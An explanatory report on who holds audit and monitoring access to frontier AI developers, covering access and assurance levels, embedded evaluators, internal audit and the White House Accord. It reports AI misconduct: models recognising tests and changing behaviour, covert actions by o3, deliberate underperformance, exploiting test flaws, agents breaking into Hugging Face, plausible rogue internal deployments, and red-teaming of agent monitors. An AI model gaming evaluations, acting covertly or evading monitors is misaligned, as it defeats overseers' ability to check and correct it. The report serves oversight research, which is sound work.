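# Who should hold audit and monitoring access to frontier AI systems, and how oversight bodies can share it

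## What audit access is and who holds it now

Audit access is the ability to examine a developer's AI systems and records and question its staff to check whether the systems are as safe as the developer claims. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems and keep much of the important information about them private. Anyone can ask ChatGPT or Claude questions and study the answers, but outsiders need the developer's help to see its unreleased models, the logs of what its AI agents do on its own computers, or the test results it left out of its published reports.

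Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company knows its own systems but has an interest in a favourable verdict, while outsiders, who may have no such interest, often lack the access they need to reach a sound one. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, they argue, because some details should stay confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for letting outsiders in, which is that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A few people therefore have to examine the systems on everyone else's behalf. Brundage and colleagues expect this to matter more with time, because developers may keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only and more capable models may deceive their testers or do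 badly on purpose.

### Four terms

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software and safeguards around it. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a frontier system now but will no longer be one once rival systems improve enough, even if it doesn't change. The definition includes safeguards because the same model can refuse a dangerous request in the public product and comply with it in a version with fewer guardrails.

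An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four, so it narrowed its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

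An audit is a check of a developer's claims or practices against a standard, by someone who did not make the claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did something of this kind in what it calls a review of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Testing the model could not have revealed this fault, because it was in the company's argument. Brundage and colleagues want "frontier AI auditing" to mean something more demanding than such a review, with deep access to non-public information and a scope that covers the whole company. In January 2026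 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

Monitoring is ongoing observation of training, internal use or deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI both run systems that watch the AI agents working inside the company for signs of misbehaviour. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system in the spring of 2026, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI in the autumn. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. The companies do the monitoring, and the outsiders tested over a few weeks whether it works.

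Continuing observation matters because the other checks become outdated. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment, when users and surroundings change in ways that no pre-release test could fully anticipate.

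### What access can cover

Audit access has several parts, and a company can grant some while refusing others.

- Model outputs. With black-box access an evaluator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more. Some evaluators also get outputs that customers do not normally see, such as the raw chain of thought, which is the working text that a model writes on the way to an answer.
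- Model internals. White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and its activations (the values it computes while it handles an input). Permission to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further, is a separate matter, and it lets testers find out what the model could do after some extra training.
- Training data and records. These include the data itself, the source code, figures on the use of computing power, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.
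- Logs of internal use. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, is to see records of behaviour that OpenAI flagged in its models and of how the company intervened.
- Documents. Risk reports, minutes of safety decisions and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough to use) all belong here.
- Staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, explained the value of interviews in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): employees help an evaluator find the blind spots. She would add the company's internal chat, where staff discuss their work with one another.
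- Infrastructure. An evaluator who wants to run experiments, and not only read about the company's, needs its code and tools. METR has argued that such an evaluator should ideally have what an employee studying similar questions would have, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's description of what its outside assessors may see, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, mentions most of the items on this list, though each assessor gets only those that suit its evaluation. Even very deep access has gaps. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR team at Anthropic has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. A phrase like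 "employee-like access" is therefore a poor guide to what an assessor can see until someone has checked each item.

### Who holds access today

Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by how deeply they can usually see. A company's own teams have white-box access. Trusted third parties have grey-box access, meaning they see some internal material under controlled conditions, and regulators have grey-box access or better. Academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have only black-box access. The scheme is useful, but it omits whom each body answers to and what stops the developer from denying it access, both of which matter a good deal for oversight. The table below covers the main kinds of oversight body, which here means anyone who examines a developer.

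| Oversight body | Answers to | Basis of access today |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | The board | Its place in the company's own governance |
| Private evaluator, such as METR, Apollo Research or Transluce | Its own board and funders | The developer's consent, usually under a contract |
| Government technical institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The government department it belongs to | Mostly agreement with the developer |
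| Regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office | The government or commission above it, and the courts | Law, where a legislature has passed one |
| Security agency | The executive | Agreement or national-security law, depending on the country |
| Legislature, such as the US Senate | Voters | Power to call witnesses and demand papers |
| Independent researchers and users | Their own institutions, if any | The public product, on the developer's terms of use |

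Brundage and colleagues point out that access by agreement has let the British and American institutes find safety problems in models before release, which the developers then dealt with. But much of the access in the right-hand column depends on the developer's consent. NPR found no law that obliges a developer to bring in outside evaluators. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers do so but doesn't require it. In the United States, six companies signed a White House document in September 2026 promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that promise is also voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

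Bodies with stronger powers may still rely on those with weaker ones. The US Senate, which can compel witnesses, received written testimony about incidents involving AI agents from METR's president, Chris Painter, on 30 September 2026. METR gets access only when a developer grants it.

### How far practice has moved

METR's access to frontier developers has grown since its first evaluations. It tested GPT-4 and Claude while it was still a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR later said that this work should not be regarded as an audit of either model. It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, carried out under a nondisclosure agreement, with no right to share its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version. By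 October 2025 METR was reading an unredacted Anthropic risk report and a draft of the company's internal review of it, and interviewing key employees. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an exercise that, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. METR concluded that the agents inside these companies plausibly had the means to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. It could hardly have reached this finding about internal use from the public products alone. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and office space. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organisations as assessors. Outsiders who work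 inside a developer with access approaching an employee's are now called embedded evaluators. How close their access comes to an employee's is disputed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for doing this without being forced to, but says the result falls short of what its chief executive had promised.

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a series of admissions about similar behaviour followed. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The events made audit access a public issue because outsiders could find out why the agents had acted as they did only to the extent that OpenAI opened its records to them.

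### The choices a designer has to make

Anyone arranging access first needs to know what question it is meant to answer, because testing a model for biological knowledge and checking a company's safety decisions require quite different items from the list above. They then have to decide who holds the access, by what right, who receives the findings, and who else shares them.

Fewer organisations could hold audit access than the table suggests. One industry figure told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and people with the right skills often already have some connection to the companies they would examine. Anthropic and OpenAI also currently choose their own reviewers, which experts told Reuters threatens the reviewers' independence.

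An access right is an entitlement to see or test something, and it can rest on consent, contract or law. SecureBio's lost day shows that an agreed timetable may be of little use to an evaluator who cannot enforce it. Compulsory power is a legal power to demand information or access, with a penalty for refusal. A body with that power would be in a stronger position, provided it also had people who knew what to ask for.

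Findings need a reporting line to someone who can act on them. METR's early tests had no reporting line outside the companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will get a version that may not include results on models OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed from it. A board committee can press management to change course, but it is less clear what a regulator or a customer could do with the public version.

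The question of sharing arises once a company has more than one overseer, as OpenAI now does. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. METR will study alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Goodfire, which builds tools for reading a model's internals, will help analyse models during training. Together they may see more than any one body could, but all four could miss a problem that falls between two of their remits. Each additional holder of access also adds a place from which secrets can leak. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although the key was for public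 models only and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

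## Matching the access to the question

Anyone who arranges audit access should start by writing down the question the auditor has to answer. If the question is whether a model favours one group of loan applicants over another, an auditor can learn most of the answer by sending the model applications and reading its replies. If the question is whether managers overruled their safety staff before a release, the auditor needs minutes, internal messages and people to interview, because prompting the model won't help. The kind of access required rules out some of the bodies that might hold it. A university group can easily hold a key to a model's public interface, but few companies would let it read their minutes.

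Even questions that only call for testing can require different tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three claims that an evaluation might support. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could build. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant. To find out whether safeguards hold, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could carry out. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant details available, so an evaluator using a harness that didn't do this would have underestimated the model.

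The question should also specify what the auditor is examining. Brundage and colleagues warn of abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about what it covered but still misleads people about the company. For example, an auditor might approve the flagship product without examining an internal research model that has wider permissions. Or the public interface might be well defended while the servers that store the weights are easy to break into. To answer a question about the whole company, an auditor therefore needs to see its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

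### Access Levels for the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three Access Levels to fill this gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it, and includes everything in the level before. Their definition of "black-box" access is slightly broader than usual and covers the raw chain of thought and versions of the model without safeguards.

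| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about the company's own test results | Basic assurance; finds obvious weaknesses. Suits minor updates and low-risk models |
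| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Non-public tool settings, detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Targeted tests and stress tests of safeguards. Suits models with large jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets, the safety filters themselves | Full internal test reports, breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds, rules on employee access | The most accurate estimate of what the model can do, and checks on the company's reported results. Suits cases where release depends on the findings |

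Log-probabilities record how likely the model was to produce each word, so an evaluator who has them can read off the chance of a particular answer instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. Gradients show how small changes inside the model would alter its output, which lets evaluators search for attacks much more efficiently than by guessing prompts. Deeper access also makes leaks more damaging, which is one reason companies resist it.

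Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code and think companies could already offer AL2. They acknowledge that the Code leaves room for other readings. When they wrote, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

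AL1 and AL2 both come with at least 20 business days, which the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 comes with more. Actual periods have often been much shorter. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. The scheme attributes AL1's weak conclusions partly to a lack of time to design new tests, although its table gives AL1 the full 20 days. A company can mix levels, for instance by giving deep access to the model with few documents, but documents are of limited use without time to read them.

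### Assurance levels for a whole company

The Access Levels describe what an evaluator may see, while Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusion, usually one about a company. The costs below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it supports | What could escape |
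|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, some documents, key staff | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records, staff from several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, long-running concealment |
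| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, records of computing use, any decision or process | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, full access for several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

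The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is perhaps the most important. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor uses them as a guide, relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. AAL-2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. The two highest levels try to remove that assumption, and Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms-control treaties.

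They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They were much less sure about AAL-3 and AAL-4, which they thought might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon.

The levels also limit who could do the work. A small evaluation team can manage AAL-1. AAL-2 needs a lead auditor who can bring in specialists in fields such as security or biology. AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company, and AAL-4 probably needs government involvement.

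An evaluator with AL3 access to one model could still be unable to say much about the company that built it. Both schemes are also based on expert judgement and existing practice, and neither paper measures how many more problems an auditor would find at one level than at the level below.

### Whether black-box access is enough

The debate over how much access auditors need predates these schemes. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Charnock and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. They add that there are too many possible inputs to cover by sampling. In response to the worry about theft, they also draw on Casper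 and colleagues' point that evaluators can study a model's internals through a controlled interface or on the company's premises while the weights stay on the company's servers.

In the same year, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur defended black-box access as the necessary minimum in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They argued that it gives an auditor concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever is inside the model, is easy to repeat and carries less risk than deeper access. They also wrote that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They did not settle when an auditor needs more. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

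That guarantee now looks doubtful for some questions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, bases its argument on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well during evaluation and badly after release.

The most direct evidence comes from a joint project between Apollo and OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access couldn't have run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

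Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model stated. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators of loss-of-control risks need the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and activations. If a company can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests by altering the model's internal state, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, Apollo wants them to have every kind of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

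I think this evidence is strong enough to reject black-box results as proof that a model isn't deceptive.

 

It doesn't fully support Apollo's stronger claim that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results. OpenAI describes an Apollo test in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of samples, yet still answered correctly. So awareness doesn't always change behaviour, and the case for deeper access is strongest where a model might have a reason to hide something.

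### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure the value of access. Cen had defended black-box access as a minimum two years earlier. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to carry out one audit task on a target model.

They varied three resources. At the lowest level of access (ℓ), the auditor sees only the target's final answer. Higher levels add the raw score or probabilities behind that answer, then the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. Data (n) is the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor. Compute (p) is the number of parameters in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times and drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve connects a combination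 with more access and less data to one with less access and more data, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. If performance stays the same as one resource grows, adding more of that resource doesn't help.

**Fairness.** The probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction and A is the group. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, that the researchers had trained on synthetic data to vary in fairness. The probes used 4 to 100 queries per estimate and had 500 to 200,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone were enough for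 an accurate estimate.

A dishonest developer might manipulate an audit by answering a query with the model's response to some other input. The researchers simulated this on 1,500 small classifiers, with 1 to 1,400 queries per model and probes of 500 to 100,000 parameters. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

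Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.50, however much data or compute they had. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer, nearest the input, by a further 0.05. The average with full access was therefore about 0.69, though this includes the smallest budgets. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

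These results depend on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers chose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the real ones. When they skipped that step, the raw score alone was enough to catch the cheating almost every time.

The last task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). Each model had said whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Llama once claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a kind of Kyrgyz food. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. It was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts and had about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

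The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. The AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly lower than the 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

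The averages hide large differences between models. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08. An access rule that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

The researchers then tried the probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the model lied by choosing a different answer to a multiple-choice question, the probes did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral. More transcripts usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, and deeper access did too for some kinds of lies. The likely reason is that the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

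### When one resource can replace another

The results suggest that more queries and better analysis can make up for shallow access when the information an auditor needs is already in the outputs. A fairness gap is a difference between averages of outputs, so a company that refuses to reveal a model's internals could reasonably offer the auditor more queries instead. But an auditor gains nothing from extra queries if an honest and a dishonest developer could return exactly the same output. Lie detection falls somewhere in between, since more data partly made up for missing access, and on Mistral it could do so completely.

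Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical about substitution. They argue that some backdoors would be very hard to find from outputs, even if the evaluator had the full training data. They do accept some partial substitutes. For example, log-probabilities give firmer results from fewer samples, which helps an evaluator who is short of time.

"Compute" can also mean different things. Goyal and colleagues use it to mean the size of the auditor's probe, which mattered little for detecting manipulation or lies. In a capability test, it usually means how much work the target model may do on each task, which can matter a great deal. OpenAI cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the highest budget. The small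 effect of probe size is therefore not a reason to give capability evaluators less computing power.

The simulated audits are also weak evidence about frontier models for other reasons. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers on synthetic data. The third used open language models of at most 72 billion parameters, and the probes were trained on lies the models told under instruction. The researchers knew the right answers and could train on them, whereas a real auditor may have no confirmed lies from the model being audited. Their contour plots show the best of 64 runs, which an auditor with one attempt shouldn't expect to match. A better method, though, might achieve more with the same resources. The experiments also left out documents, logs and interviews, which many audits depend on. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their curves don't represent all audit tasks. The order of importance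 they found for each task is more useful to a designer than the exact numbers.

### A single audit and continuous monitoring

An audit examines a system in depth at one date, so the auditor needs a fixed version of the model, the documents that existed at the time and access to the people who made the decisions. Monitoring is less detailed at any moment but continuous, so it needs a constant supply of information, such as logs, changes of settings and records of computing use. It also needs software that raises an alarm and someone on duty to respond.

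Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated systems would continuously monitor the public interface's behaviour and settings. Each audit conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in force, and would lapse when those conditions changed. This requires agreement on how large a change must be before the auditor has to look again, and no such agreement exists yet. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but a small change to an AI system's settings may have large effects.

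Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a 20-day pre-release evaluation that the results no longer describe the version customers get. For monitoring after release, they read the Code as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' chains of thought.

A tool that works in an audit may also fail as a monitor. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors were nearly perfect on familiar lies but poor on new ones. A monitor will eventually encounter new lies, so someone would have to keep testing and retraining it.

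Monitoring suits a body that can stay long term, but a visiting team can carry out an audit. A visiting team can also test a company's own monitoring, as METR did at Anthropic. This kind of test requires deep access for a few weeks but no permanent data feed.

### Two questions worked through

Suppose a developer's safety policy forbids releasing any model above a certain level of dangerous biological skill until particular safeguards work and a named committee has approved them. One auditor has to find out whether the company follows this policy, and another whether a new model exceeds that level. The table gives the rough minimum access each auditor needs, drawn from the two schemes and OpenAI's advice on testing.

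| | Does the developer follow its own safety policy? | Does this model have a dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Enough to rerun a sample of the company's tests and to check which safeguards are running | The release candidate and a version without refusals, safety filters off, raw chain of thought, the best available harness; fine-tuning and activations if the model may be hiding its ability |
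| Documents and people | Unredacted safety cases, test logs, release checklists, decision records, past incidents; interviews across departments | System prompt, topics in the training data, the company's own test methods and results; a technical contact |
| Time | Several months | At least 20 business days |
| Staff | A lead auditor who understands governance, an engineer to rerun tests, a security specialist if the policy covers security | Engineers skilled at getting the best out of models, and experts in the field concerned |
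| Compute | Modest: enough to repeat the sampled tests | Large: repeated attempts at several budgets, until more spending stops improving the results |

The policy question requires roughly AAL-2 access, because an auditor at AAL-1 can't detect a gap between what the documents prescribe and what people do. The auditor should choose which past releases to examine, since the company could otherwise offer only those that best followed the policy. For each release, the auditor would compare the test results with the threshold, the threshold with the committee's decision, and the decision with the safeguards running on launch day. The auditor would also interview staff to find out whether anyone objected and what happened next. A favourable answer wouldn't establish that the policy is good or that the company has disclosed all its models.

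The access needed to determine whether a model has a skill depends on the answer. A few genuine successes can show that it does, and black-box access may be enough to produce them. Someone has to read the transcripts, though, because models sometimes succeed by exploiting flaws in a test. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, then lowered the figure to about 6 hours after excluding such successes. Showing that a model lacks the skill is much harder, because the evaluator has to rule out other explanations for failure, such as a poor harness, a small budget, refusals and deliberate underperformance. If results are still improving when the budget runs out, the evaluator has found only a lower bound on what the model can do.

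The two questions suit different bodies. Checking the policy takes little computing power but requires records that companies show to very few people, so the plausible candidates are a committee of the company's own board, an evaluator who works inside the company, or a regulator that can compel disclosure. Testing the capability requires scarce experts and a lot of computing power but no access to the board's papers, so a specialist evaluator or a government technical institute could do it.

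## Access held by the company, its board and its computing suppliers

A developer's own staff already have the records that an audit of its safety decisions requires. They can read the release checklist for an unannounced model, attend the meeting where managers discuss it and ask engineers why a test result changed. Outsiders rarely get all of this access, even when they work on the company's premises. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks mostly covered narrow technical claims and largely left out the risks of a company using its own unreleased models.

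But someone who finds a problem can do little about it if they can tell only the manager who caused it. Suppose an engineer discovers that colleagues tested a model for dangerous skills on far too small a budget. If she reports to the executive in charge of the launch, that executive decides whether anyone else hears about it. Reporting to a committee of directors instead means the executive has to respond to her finding.

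Directors need internal auditors because, as Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. The OpenAI directors who dismissed its chief executive in 2023 reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them.

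### The three lines of defence

The "three lines of defence" model divides responsibility for risk among three groups inside a company. Operating teams build the product and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff advise and challenge those teams. Internal audit checks the work of both groups and reports to the board. In this model, "internal audit" means a permanent team independent of management, rather than any audit by employees.

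The origins of the three lines of defense model are unclear, but regulators began recommending it after the financial crisis of 2007–08. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the model.

A developer's operating teams run the software that monitors AI agents working inside the company. They decide which actions it records, set the level of suspicion that triggers an alert and handle the alerts. In Schuett's version for a research company, responsibility starts with each project's leader and rises to a single executive, because splitting it between two executives would dilute it.

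Risk and compliance staff, under a chief risk officer, check whether the monitoring works. They might measure how many staged incidents the software misses, or ask why the alert threshold rose just before a launch. Schuett advises against giving this job to a developer's technical safety or policy team because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management.

Internal auditors then check the work of those who monitor the AI agents. They could sample the agents' actions, including some that raised no alarm, and trace what happened to each. They could also hire outsiders to attack the system.

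Two people report to the board without going through the chief executive. The chief risk officer, who also reports to the chief executive, tells the board's risk committee how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells the audit committee how far to trust that assessment, including any flaws in its method. Without the audit report, directors would struggle to tell whether the company is safe or its risk staff are too optimistic.

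Using public information, Schuett found internal audit teams at large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, though he thought they often neglected AI's risks to society. He found no sign of such teams at smaller research companies such as OpenAI. The European Union's Code of Practice has since given companies a reason to create them. According to Gomez and colleagues, its signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but each company may choose who does the work.

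There is little evidence that the model reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality study of the whole arrangement. Some evidence supports internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though the actual risk may not have fallen. Critics add that operating teams have incentives to put profit before safety, and that risk staff may not realise they see only what those teams choose to show them. Several layers of oversight can also make everyone assume that somebody else has dealt with a problem. Banks had risk departments before 2008, but these did not prevent the financial crisis.

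How much an audit reveals also depends on what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss failures in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, and an auditor who read only the procedures could have approved them. But the company left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

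### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as one page of voluntary commitments with four layers of controls and audits. The accord's wording below comes from the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

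| Layer | What each company promised | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | How thorough the monitoring must be |
| Internal checking team | To "empower" a team that ensures the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team is independent of management, who appoints its head, what it may see |
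| External auditor or evaluator | To work with an independent outsider who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Who chooses the outsider, what access and time the outsider gets, who else may read the findings |
| Board committee | To designate an independent committee that receives reports from the operating teams and from internal and external auditors, and ensures that someone fixes any problems | What counts as independent, whether the committee can stop a release |

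The Accord is most specific about reporting. It says that both the people who run the controls and those who check them should report to directors, much as in the three lines model. But the clause doesn't stop managers from editing the reports before directors see them. The committee's strength will also depend on who can replace its members. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

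None of the four clauses lists any records, models or staff that an auditor may examine. The auditor also answers only a narrow question. If a company designs its monitor to cover half of its agents, an auditor can truthfully report that the monitor is "operating as intended". The company hasn't promised to ask anyone outside whether half is enough.

The internal checking team's job is also ambiguous. It has to find out whether the controls work and make sure problems are fixed. If its members repair a control and then approve it, they're checking their own work. The three lines model tries to prevent this by separating risk staff from internal audit.

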